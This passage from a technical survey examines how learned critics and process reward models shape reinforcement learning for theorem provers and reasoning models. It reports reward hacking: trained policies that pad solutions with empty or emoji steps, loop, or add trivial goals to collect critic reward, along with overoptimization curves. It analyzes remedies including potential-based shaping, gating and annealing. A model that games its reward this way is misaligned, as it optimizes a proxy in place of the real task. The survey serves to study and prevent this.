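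A likely reason is that much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between problems. A critic can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it ranks next steps poorly. But a prover at S has to choose between D and H, two states in the same proof. An audit should therefore also try several tactics from one state and check whether the critic's ranking of them matches the fixed prover's success.

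The network's errors also grew in the later steps of a solution. The paper suggests that early steps resemble the training data more closely, while later ones are more varied. If the same is true of Lean critics, reporting the gap separately for early and late states would help.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how a learned reward diverges from the true one. They studied language models trained on human preferences. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and recorded its gold score.

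They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the initial one. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly it turns into a decline. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The learned score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

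The formulas are empirical, but Gao and colleagues chose the one for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and therefore a later, higher peak. The difference between learned and gold scores, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign of how far the policy exploits the reward model, was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

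*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the fit had an R² between 97% and 99%. The result implies that, if data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the improvement by only about 11%.

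Retraining the reward model during optimization also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final gold score. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the benefits began to level off after three rounds.

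None of these studies involved formal proofs, so their constants don't indicate how long a prover can safely train against a critic. The true reward may not follow the typical curve either. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n in which it could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A prover whose success has not yet peaked may still be exploiting its critic on some theorems.

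### What the kernel can settle

Theorem proving needs no gold model, because the kernel can confirm an actual success. But this works only for states that a search settles within its budget, either by finding a proof or by proving the negation of one of the state's goals.

Unresolved cases can make up most of the data. Wu and colleagues spent about 21,364 CPU days trying to prove or disprove roughly 82,000 theorems. They proved 10,880 and disproved 3,195. The 83% that remained unresolved took 98.5% of the computing time.

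Realized proof success is well defined even for an unresolved state, since it depends only on what the stated prover achieves with the stated budget. It doesn't show whether the state is provable. Suppose an auditor samples 400 top-scored states with a mean score of 0.8 and finds 120 proved, 40 refuted and 240 unresolved. Realized success is 30%, so the gap is 0.5, but the share of provable states could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The critic might be badly wrong, or it might correctly recognize provable states that this prover can't finish. Reporting the three counts separately makes this uncertainty visible, and rerunning some unresolved states with a much larger budget can narrow it.

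### Value error and lost proofs

A recent theory connects errors in a critic to the number of proofs a prover loses. Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026), in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*, define statistical provability as the probability that a given prover reaches a verified proof within a budget of B calls to the proof assistant, averaged over the theorems it receives. They consider a prover that learns to predict the chance of success after each possible action and then always takes the action with the highest prediction. With high probability,

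best possible success − learned prover's success ≤ 2 × ε × L

where ε is an upper limit on the prediction error and L is the average number of calls before the prover either succeeds or runs out of budget. If ε is 0.01 and L is 10, the prover loses at most 20 percentage points. If ε is 0.05, the limit is 100 points and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The full version of the bound weights each step's error by the share of attempts still unsolved at that step. Only errors on states the prover visits therefore count, which supports sampling from those states. But ε limits the largest error in the relevant region, not the average, so a critic with a gap close to zero can still have a very large ε, as the one in the n ≤ n^2 example does.

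An audit doesn't measure ε directly, because the theory compares predictions with the best success any prover could achieve within the budget, and a fixed prover will often fall short of that. The bound also assumes that the training data cover the states the learned prover compares, and that the prover never backtracks. Sonoda and colleagues warn that the bound no longer applies if a new prover leaves the covered region. Training on a critic's score can push the prover out of that region, so each new version needs an audit on its own states.

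## Paying for changes in critic value instead of for high values

The basic shaping reward gives the prover the critic's score at every step. This is also the usual design outside theorem proving. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the objective for step-level rewards as the expected sum of the scores of all the steps. If scores are positive, the prover can collect more reward by adding steps, even useless ones. Rewarding the change in score removes this incentive, but only under conditions that are easy to break in theorem proving.

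### Padding in informal mathematics

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the team that measured overoptimization curves) showed how bad the problem can get. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with PPO on mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was the sum of a success reward for the right answer and a PRM's score for each step.

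In the PRM's training data, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations that a model wrote from the end of that step reached the right answer. A pointless step therefore usually counts as correct, because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem afterwards.

The trained model learned to write many short, empty steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (score 0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), and ended with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13. The rewards added up to 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

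The paper proposes two remedies. If s_k is the PRM's score after step k of a solution with K steps, they are:

Clip: reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0)

Delta: reward for step k = s_k − s_(k+1), except that step K − 1 earns s_(K−1) and step K earns 0

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and caps the result at zero. Steps that score at least η get zero reward and the rest get a negative reward, so padding can't raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so most of the terms cancel in the sum, leaving the first step's score. Both methods add the success reward to these step rewards.

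| Reward | MATH accuracy, most likely answer | MATH accuracy, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success reward only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success + PRM score at every step (after 1 of 5 epochs) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Success + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Success + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both remedies clearly prevent the collapse, but how much they add to the success reward is less clear. Across six models, the combination changed accuracy on the most likely answer by −0.4 to +0.9 percentage points compared with the success reward alone, and raised accuracy on sampled answers by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper gives one figure per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

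Two more obvious remedies, a fixed penalty per step and an average over steps, did worse in a test on artificially padded solutions. Both could still score a padded solution higher than the original. Averaging fails because repeating a high-scoring step raises the average. PURE, the method in Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, uses roughly the worst step's score instead of the sum.

### Potential-based shaping

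A general solution had existed since 1999. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lacked a particular form. In one early case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles. Their form starts from a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and pays the following for a step from s to s′:

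F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a proof-progress critic, the natural potential is Φ(s) = λV(s), the shaping weight times the critic's score. With γ = 1, an attempt that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_N earns

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Every intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. A loop that returns to its starting state earns nothing, and neither does a padding step that leaves the score unchanged. If the critic's scores lie between 0 and 1, an attempt can't earn more than λ in total, however long it is.

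When γ is below 1, idling slightly changes the reward. At a state that scores 0.6, a useless step with γ = 0.99 reduces the reward by 0.006λ. But if the potential is minus the number of remaining steps, a useless step increases the reward. At a distance of five, it adds (0.99 × (−5) + 5)λ = 0.05λ. Later rewards offset this gain, but an algorithm that uses only the next few rewards might reinforce the idling.

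The theorem states that adding F doesn't change which policies are optimal. This is true for any potential, so even a badly wrong critic can't make a bad policy optimal. The conditions are:

- The potential depends only on the state. If the critic also reads earlier tactics, as the *LeanProgress* critic can, those tactics have to count as part of the state.
- The γ in the shaping reward is the same one that the learning algorithm uses.
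- Nothing is left over at the end. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last term, γ^N Φ(s_N), shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, the potential at the end has to be zero.
- The learner chooses actions by comparing their values, so adding the same constant to all of them makes no difference. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out that the proofs rely on this.

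*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. The theorem covers only which policies are optimal, so it doesn't guarantee that a prover with a limited training budget will find one.

### When an attempt runs out of budget

The third condition is the easiest to break in theorem proving. Most attempts on hard theorems end because the prover reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time. A straightforward program computes λ(V(s′) − V(s)) for each tactic and stops when the attempt stops. The prover's total from these terms is then λ(V(s_N) − V(s_0)), which depends on the final state.

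In the n ≤ n^2 example, S scores 0.4, the unprovable state D scores 0.9 and the provable state H scores 0.6. A failed attempt that stops at D earns λ(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.5λ, while one that stops at H earns 0.2λ. Suppose GRPO compares four failed attempts, two that stopped at D and two that stopped at H. The mean reward is 0.35λ and the standard deviation is 0.15λ, so the attempts at D get an advantage of +1 and those at H get −1. The update reinforces the move to the dead end, and a smaller shaping weight λ wouldn't help because λ cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

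*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a more extreme example. An agent can end its task in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

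The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, for whatever reason. An attempt that times out at D then earns +0.5λ on entering D and −0.9λ when it stops, for a total of −0.4λ. One that times out at H earns +0.2λ and −0.6λ, which also totals −0.4λ. A state keeps its usual potential for any attempt that passes through it and continues.

Skipping the last shaping reward is not enough. Grześ suggested this in earlier work but later showed that it only moves the problem back one step, because the attempt then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. In Lean, a prover could reach D, take one more harmless step and still keep the 0.5λ.

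Finished proofs can be an exception. If γ = 1 and only finished proofs keep a potential, say λ, every proof gets a reward of 1 + λ instead of 1, which still ranks provers by how often they succeed.

### What the guarantee costs

With the terminal potential at zero, the four failed attempts all earn −0.4λ, so their advantages are all zero, as they would be with no shaping reward. The critic was supposed to help the prover learn from groups like this, but it has no effect here.

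The same thing happens if the algorithm gives each tactic its own return. With γ = 1, the return from state s onwards is the outcome reward minus λV(s), and λV(s) is the same whichever tactic is chosen in s. Devlin and Kudenko prove that shaping shifts the expected return of every action by the potential of the current state. A baseline that estimates the return from each state therefore learns to include −λV(s), and subtracting the baseline removes the shaping reward from the advantage. The advantage is then the outcome minus the usual chance of success from that state.

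The shaping reward can therefore help only if the algorithm doesn't wait for the full return. Many algorithms take one or a few real rewards and replace the rest with an estimate from a learned value function, which is called bootstrapping. With γ = 1, the one-step version of the advantage is

reward + b(s′) − b(s)

where b is the learned estimate. Early in training, b may be close to zero everywhere. The move to H then has an advantage of 0.2λ, so the prover gets useful feedback before it has finished a single proof. But the move to D has an advantage of 0.5λ, so the critic's error affects the update as well.

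The error fades as b improves. Once b correctly predicts the shaped return, the critic's scores cancel out, and the advantage of a move is the change in the real chance of success. If the prover succeeds from S 64% of the time, as in the earlier example, moving to D has an advantage of −0.64 and moving to H has one of +0.16. Devlin and Kudenko cite a related proof by Wiewiora that potential-based shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to starting the learner's value estimates at that potential. The critic then serves as a first guess that experience can correct. However, if the prover stops trying H early on, it won't collect the experience needed to correct that guess.

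PPO typically uses a parameter to mix short and long returns. At one end, it uses only one-step returns, and at the other, it uses full returns, where shaping cancels. Between the two, relying more on the critic provides more guidance but also makes training more vulnerable to the critic's errors.

Each tactic's reward must include later changes in score as well as its own, because the changes telescope only when they are added up. Without the later changes, the move to D still earns 0.5λ, and the −0.9λ at the end goes to whichever tactic came last. Subtracting V(S) doesn't affect the choice at S, since it lowers the reward for both moves by the same amount. D still leads by 0.3λ, just as it did when the prover received the full score.

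Kim and Yun credit tactics individually in this way, but their rewards come from Lean's error messages. They interpret these rewards as a rough form of potential-based shaping. They also tried a return-based version, which solved 57.5% of miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem, compared with 59.2% for their main method. They found this version unstable and attributed the instability to the lack of a value function to control scale and noise. This is a problem for potential-based shaping because the design with the better guarantee may be harder to train.

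### Why Delta is not potential-based shaping

Delta rewards step k with its score minus the next one, s_k − s_(k+1), whereas potential-based shaping subtracts the previous one, s_k − s_(k−1). Under Delta, a solution whose score rises steadily therefore earns negative rewards along the way.

The sign determines which score remains in the return after the terms cancel. Under potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the return from step k is the outcome minus λs_(k−1), and s_(k−1) is already fixed when the prover chooses step k. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta the return from any step but the last is αs_k plus the success reward, where α is the weight on the PRM. Because s_k depends directly on the step chosen, the critic still influences that choice.

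The table shows the shaping return credited to the first tactic when the prover moves to D or H, takes one useless step there, and stops without a proof. The values are for γ = 1 and, for Clip, η = 0.7.

| Reward form | Move to D | Move to H |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 1.8λ | 1.2λ |
| Clip | 0 | −0.2λ |
| Delta | 0.9λ | 0.6λ |
| Change in score, final score kept | 0.5λ | 0.2λ |
| Change in score, terminal potential zero | −0.4λ | −0.4λ |

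Only the last form treats the two dead attempts alike. Clip and Delta stop the prover from accumulating reward through padding, but both still favour D. The effect of this depends on how often H leads to a proof. Gao and colleagues gave the PRM a weight of 1 and the success reward a weight of 5, which corresponds to λ = 0.2. If H has an 80% chance of success, Delta gives the move to H an expected return of 0.12 + 0.8 = 0.92, compared with 0.18 for D. On a hard theorem where that chance is 5%, the return for H falls to 0.17, slightly below that for D.

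The paper correctly notes that Delta's total return is bounded, since it equals α times the first step's score plus the success reward. But policy-gradient methods credit each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, on the assumption that it can't affect earlier ones. Under Delta, step k does affect an earlier reward, because the reward for step k − 1 contains −s_k. The algorithm ignores this deduction when it credits step k, so it doesn't optimize the bounded total.

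This may be why Delta can help at all. It gives each step one direct signal from the PRM, which potential-based shaping with full returns can't do. Delta also creates a slight incentive to delay the end of a solution, because the last step earns only the success reward and adding a step before it would earn a further αs_k. Applying Clip first removes that incentive by making all scores zero or negative. This might explain why the combination did best on the most likely answer, although Clip alone was slightly better on sampled answers.

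### A critic that changes during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, but a critic in use will probably need retraining. Devlin and Kudenko show that the guarantee survives if the potential of each state is the one it had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The amount subtracted on leaving a state then equals the amount added on entering it, so the sum telescopes as before. They tested this with random potentials that never converged.

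Suppose the critic scores state D at 0.9 when the prover enters it, and an update then lowers the score to 0.3. If the program subtracts the new score when the prover leaves, the prover keeps 0.6λ of unearned reward. The program can prevent this by storing the score on arrival and subtracting that stored score later, or by scoring the whole attempt afterwards with one version of the critic.

With GRPO, all attempts in a group should be scored by the same version of the critic. The total shaping reward still includes −λV(S), which cancels within a group only if V(S) is the same for every attempt. If a critic update raises V(S) from 0.4 to 0.5 halfway through a group, this term lowers the later attempts' rewards by an extra 0.1λ, regardless of their quality.

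A fixed potential has the same effect as a choice of starting value estimates, but Devlin and Kudenko prove that a changing potential does not, because each change influences exploration again. For a prover that learns from bootstrapped returns, retraining the critic can therefore introduce new errors after the value function has corrected the old ones. The terminal potential must still be zero. Devlin and Kudenko's proof omits the final term because it sums an infinite sequence of rewards, but Grześ notes that his result also applies to changing potentials.

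### States with several goals

If the critic scores the goals in a proof state separately, the designer must choose how to combine the scores. A poor choice can undermine a reward for changes in critic value, because the prover can create new goals at will.

Averaging the scores of the open goals is the worst option. Suppose the only open goal is hard and scores 0.2. The prover can introduce nine trivial goals such as 0 = 0, each scoring 1, and leave them unproved. This raises the average to 0.92 without any progress on the hard goal.

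| Open goals and their scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard goal (0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus nine trivial goals (1.0 each) | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus nine trivial goals (0.97 each) | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ten moderately hard goals (0.5 each) | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022) uses the product of the goals' scores, treating each score as the probability of proving that goal and assuming that the goals are independent. Adding trivial goals then doesn't raise the value, and may lower it slightly if the critic isn't quite sure of them. But the product can undervalue a good case split. If ten cases each score 0.5 and all depend on the same lemma, a prover that can prove one can probably prove them all, so the real chance may be close to 0.5 instead of 0.001.

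The minimum has the opposite weakness, because the chance of proving every goal can't be higher than the chance of proving the hardest one but can be much lower. A prover could raise the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 by replacing one hard goal with ten moderately hard ones, even if it then has almost no chance of proving them all. For critics that predict a probability, the product therefore seems harder to exploit.

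The minimum makes more sense for critics that count steps. AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025), receives a reward of −1 for each tactic. When a state splits into independent goals, its return is the lowest of their returns, which corresponds to the longest branch of the proof. A trivial side goal can't raise this return, but it doesn't lower it either as long as its own proof is shorter than the longest branch, so the prover has no reason to avoid such goals.

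Rewarding each new goal separately is also a mistake. If a goal that scores 0.6 splits into four that score 0.9 each, the reward is λ(4 × 0.9 − 0.6) = 3.0λ. The sum of rewards over a proof telescopes only if each state has a single potential for all its open goals.

Some goals can't be scored separately. Kripner and Straka describe how the transitivity lemma turns 2 ≤ 5 into the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m is a placeholder for a number still to be chosen. Applied to the false statement 5 ≤ 2, the same lemma gives 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2. Each is easy on its own, but no number satisfies both. A critic that scored them separately could give each a 1, and the product would rise from 0 to 1. *NanoProof* and *HyperTree Proof Search* both keep goals together when they share a placeholder.

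Counting goals instead of scoring them doesn't seem to work well either. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, a reward that compares the number of goals before and after each tactic did slightly worse than a plain success-or-failure reward, which reached 68.4%.

### Blocking loops during the search

The search program can also reject loops directly, as *REAP* does. Kripner and Straka use a similar rule, since any proof found after returning to an earlier goal would also have worked the first time. When comparing goals, they ignore spacing and the order and names of hypotheses. In a typical run, this rule rejected 18% of otherwise valid tactics.

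That is a high rate for a prover whose reward already favoured short proofs, which suggests that loops are common even when they earn no reward. If the prover had received the full score as its reward at every step, each of those tactics could have increased its total reward. Kripner and Straka didn't measure how much the rule improves the success rate.

To catch padding that the rule misses, they also try removing each tactic from a finished proof and check whether the rest still works. This shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. One proof that x^2 + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) went from 30 tactics to 3. The prover trains only on the shortened version, so it doesn't learn to imitate the padding. The method needs a working proof to test against, so it can't clean up failed attempts.

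## Capping and annealing the shaping weight

With full returns, potential-based shaping is safe but has no effect, and the forms that do have an effect can still favour the dead end D. A designer who wants the critic to influence training can at least limit that influence by keeping the shaping weight λ small or lowering it over time. Both measures protect less than they appear to, partly because GRPO rescales the rewards.

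### The cap

Let F be an attempt's total shaping reward, not yet multiplied by λ. Suppose F always lies between F_min and F_max, a range of width W. A verified proof then earns at least 1 + λF_min, and a failed attempt earns at most λF_max, so

worst proof − best failure ≥ 1 + λF_min − λF_max = 1 − λW

If λW is below 1, every proof earns more than every failure, however wrong the critic is.

W depends on the form of the reward. If the prover receives the change in score at each step and keeps the final score, and scores run from 0 to 1, then W is 1 for any given theorem and λ can take any value below 1. If it receives the full score at every step, a 50-step attempt can collect up to 50, so λ has to be below 0.02. With the weights that Gao, Xu and colleagues used, their padded solution received a PRM reward about 29 times the reward for a correct answer.

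The cap compares finished attempts, but the prover has to choose a tactic before it knows how the attempt will end. If the shaping reward is the change in score, with the final score kept and a finished proof counted as a score of 1, moving from S to D earns 0.5λ for certain. Moving to H earns 0.2λ if the attempt fails and 1 + 0.6λ if it succeeds. At λ = 0.5, well under the cap, D earns 0.25, and H has a higher expected reward only if it leads to a proof more than 12.5% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the threshold falls to 2.9%. Harder theorems need a smaller λ. If H succeeds only 1% of the time, λ has to be below about 0.034.

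The cap also doesn't change the ranking of failed attempts, which is the only signal on a theorem the prover has never solved.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

Under GRPO, a small λ doesn't keep the updates from failed attempts small, because λ cancels out of the advantages in any group where every attempt fails, as it did for the attempts that stopped at D and H in the previous section. Suppose one of four failed attempts stops at D, one stops at H, and two never get past S. Their rewards are 0.5λ, 0.2λ, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.175λ and a standard deviation of 0.205λ, so their advantages are 1.59, 0.12, −0.86 and −0.86.

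These numbers are the same at λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.001. Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so a small enough λ would change the numbers. The 1.59 for D is close to the 1.73 that a lone proof gets in a group of four without shaping, so the update reinforces a step into a dead end almost as strongly as it would a real proof.

The cap works as intended when the group contains a proof. If a proof replaces one of the attempts at S and λ is 0.1, the outcome reward accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the advantages are 1.73 for the proof, −0.52 for D, −0.58 for H and −0.63 for S. The critic still gives D a slightly higher advantage than H, but the update discourages both.

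The same cancellation occurs in other tasks. *GDPO* (2026), on training with several rewards, points out that GRPO gives the same advantages to rewards of 0 and 1 as to rewards of 0 and 2. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommender systems, calculates how large the effect can be. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation of a mixed group lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, one person's vote can count as much as all 40. One model trained this way diverged after about 850 steps, but another, trained with an added control on length, did not, so the paper treats this as the worst case, not the usual one.

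A proof can even have a negative advantage. Suppose three proofs receive rewards of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.4, and a failure receives 0.4. The cap keeps every proof's reward above the failure's, but the mean is 1.05, so the update discourages the first proof.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo et al., 2026) tested mixed rewards on an 8-billion-parameter Lean prover. The prover received +1 for a proof and −1 for a failure, plus two rule-based rewards, one for short output and one for unrepetitive output, each between −1 and 1. The added rewards can vary by 4 in total, which is twice the cap, because a proof earns only 2 more than a failure. Compared with training on the proof reward alone, the share of miniF2F solved fell from 84.8% to 83.2%, and the number of Putnam problems solved fell from 27 to 24. These are averages over ten runs, so the drop is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show whether weights within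 the cap would have avoided it.

### Restoring the weight

The table compares several remedies at λ = 0.1, using the two groups of four described above.

| Method | D, when all four fail | D, when one succeeds | The proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total reward | +1.59 | −0.52 | +1.73 |
| Outcome and shaping normalized separately | +0.16 | −0.50 | +1.85 |
| No division by the standard deviation | +0.03 | −0.23 | +0.78 |
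| Shaping only in groups that contain a proof | 0 | −0.52 | +1.73 |
| Shaping only for the proofs themselves | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

*GDPO* proposes normalizing the outcome and shaping rewards separately, then adding the two sets of advantages with their weights. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) does the same with a process reward, to keep its noise out of the correctness signal. Because λ now multiplies the advantages, it no longer cancels. However, normalization still removes the scale of the differences between the critic's scores. If four failed attempts score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, they get advantages just as large as if their scores were far apart.

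The cap on λ also changes, because in normalized units a proof scores at least 2 more than a failure, while the shaping advantages of two attempts in a group of G can differ by up to √(2G). A proof is therefore guaranteed to outrank every failure only if λ is below 2/√(2G), which is 0.71 for a group of four and 0.25 for a group of 32.

*GDPO* also divides the combined advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses the method to train a model that turns music into programs, explains that this step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards. But if no group in the batch contains a proof, the division cancels λ again. If a share q of the groups contains both proofs and failures, and the two kinds of advantage are uncorrelated, the effective weight is roughly λ/√(q + λ²). With λ = 0.1, it is 0.14 when half the groups are mixed, 0.30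 when a tenth are, and 0.71 when only one in a hundred is. On a training set of very hard theorems, it is better to leave this step out.

Dr. GRPO skips the division, which preserves both λ and the size of the critic's preferences but gives rare proofs less weight. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, a lone success in a group of eight loses about two thirds of its advantage, and in groups of 64 to 128 it can lose up to nine tenths. Those rare successes are the most valuable data on hard theorems. A larger learning rate would make up for the loss on average, but it wouldn't restore their extra weight relative to successes on easy theorems.

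Shaping only in groups that contain a proof removes the cause of the problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, already drops groups in which the attempts all succeed or all fail, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes. With a shaping reward, the program has to apply this test to the outcome rewards alone, because a group of failures with different critic scores would pass a test of the total reward.

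There is some evidence that such groups do harm. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of a search engine. They rewarded it for correct answers and for reasoning that another language model judged good. Their system filters out questions on which the model's attempts are all correct or all wrong. When they removed the filter, training collapsed in its late stages, and the share of exact answers on one benchmark fell from 41.0% to 18.8%, below the 36.4% that plain GRPO reached without the extra rewards. The extra rewards may not be the only cause, since plain GRPO without a filter also became unstable for a while.

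The drawback is that the critic no longer helps on unsolved theorems. An alternative that takes more compute is to keep sampling. When every attempt in a group fails, Yan and colleagues draw new groups until one contains a proof or they reach a fixed limit. They report that this helped most on the harder benchmarks.

They also propose a rule for mixed rewards in which the sign of the advantage depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, and the extra rewards affect only its size. While the success rate on a problem is low, a failed attempt gets an advantage between −1 and 0, and the failure with the best extra rewards is penalized least. With this rule the prover solved 85.3% of miniF2F and 31 Putnam problems, slightly more than with the plain outcome reward, though its training set also contained more hard problems. If the extra reward came from the critic, the four failed attempts in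 the example would get 0 for D, −0.6 for H and −1 for each attempt at S. The update would no longer reinforce D directly, but it would penalize H, so the prover would still drift away from the better move.

### Paying only for verified success

The last row of the table is the strictest version, where an attempt earns a shaping reward only if it succeeds itself. Every failure earns 0, so this version satisfies the cap for any λ if the shaping reward is never negative.

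*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first posted as *Posterior-GRPO*) tested this on code generation with a 7-billion-parameter language model. A separate learned model scored the reasoning that preceded each program, and the language model received that score only if the program passed all its tests. The language model averaged 58.5% over several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained on the tests alone and 50.4% before training. The same method raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%.

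The researchers also tried two looser versions. When they added the reasoning score to the reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the share of tests passed worked better than adding it, but worse than the strict rule. This is a warning against a similar compromise in Lean, such as multiplying the critic's score by the share of goals closed, a share the prover can raise by adding trivial goals.

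The gain in *ReCode* probably won't fully carry over to proof-progress critics. Its reward model judged the quality of reasoning, which can vary a lot between two working programs. A proof-progress critic estimates whether an attempt will succeed, and for a finished proof that is already known. Its scores along the way could still favour some proofs over others, but a high score halfway through is little reason to think a proof is better. With strict gating, the critic can therefore do little harm, but it also adds almost no useful training signal.

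### Lowering the weight over time

Annealing means reducing λ during training. The usual argument for it is that an imperfect critic helps most at the start, when successes are rare, and does the most harm at the end, when the prover has had time to find the critic's errors.

*SophiaVL-R1* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used annealing to train a model that reasons about images. A learned model scored the reasoning, and the weight on that score decayed as e^(−t/T), where t is the current step and T the total number of steps, so the weight was still 37% of its initial value at the end of training.

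| Training reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Outcome + reasoning score, constant weight | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| The same, with annealing | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| The same, with annealing and a trust weight | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |

On two of these three benchmarks, the model did worse with a constant-weight reasoning score than with no reasoning score, but annealing the weight made it do better than with none. The trust weight in the last row is based on the average scores of right and wrong answers to the same question. If wrong answers score higher, the weight falls to e^(−difference). This check for a misleading critic takes little compute, but the correction is mild. If wrong answers average 0.9 and right ones 0.6, the score keeps 74% of its weight. The check also needs at least one right and one wrong answer, so it can't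 detect a misleading critic on a theorem the prover never solves.

*From Sufficiency to Reflection* shows that the timing of annealing matters. It kept the extra rewards at nearly full weight for most of training, then switched them off within a few dozen steps around the 90% mark. This schedule did best of those tested, followed by a constant weight. A steady linear decline did worst, with 2.35 percentage points fewer exact answers on average than the late switch-off. The paper attributes this to the linear schedule withdrawing the extra rewards too early.

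Neither schedule would lower the weight soon enough to prevent a fast exploit. In *ReCode*, the ungated score was close to its maximum after 50 steps. In a run of 500 steps, the *SophiaVL-R1* schedule would have lowered the weight by only about 10% by step 50, and the *From Sufficiency to Reflection* schedule would hardly have changed it. Annealing also may not undo a habit the prover has already learned. In *REAP*, the prover kept packing tactics together even with the critic switched off.

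GRPO can also cancel the annealing. Both papers apply the declining weight to the rewards before group normalization. When every outcome reward in a group is the same, as when all attempts at a theorem fail, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight until it is practically zero. For annealing to work on unsolved theorems, the program has to apply the weight after normalization or skip the division.

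The schedule can follow each theorem's solve rate instead of the training step. One option is to multiply λ by 1 − p, where p is the share of recent attempts that succeeded. A theorem solved in three out of four attempts keeps a quarter of the weight, and one the prover has never solved keeps all of it. This assumes the critic is reliable on unsolved theorems, where it has not been tested. If a theorem is false because of a faulty formalization, its solve rate stays at zero, and the prover trains on the critic's scores for it indefinitely.

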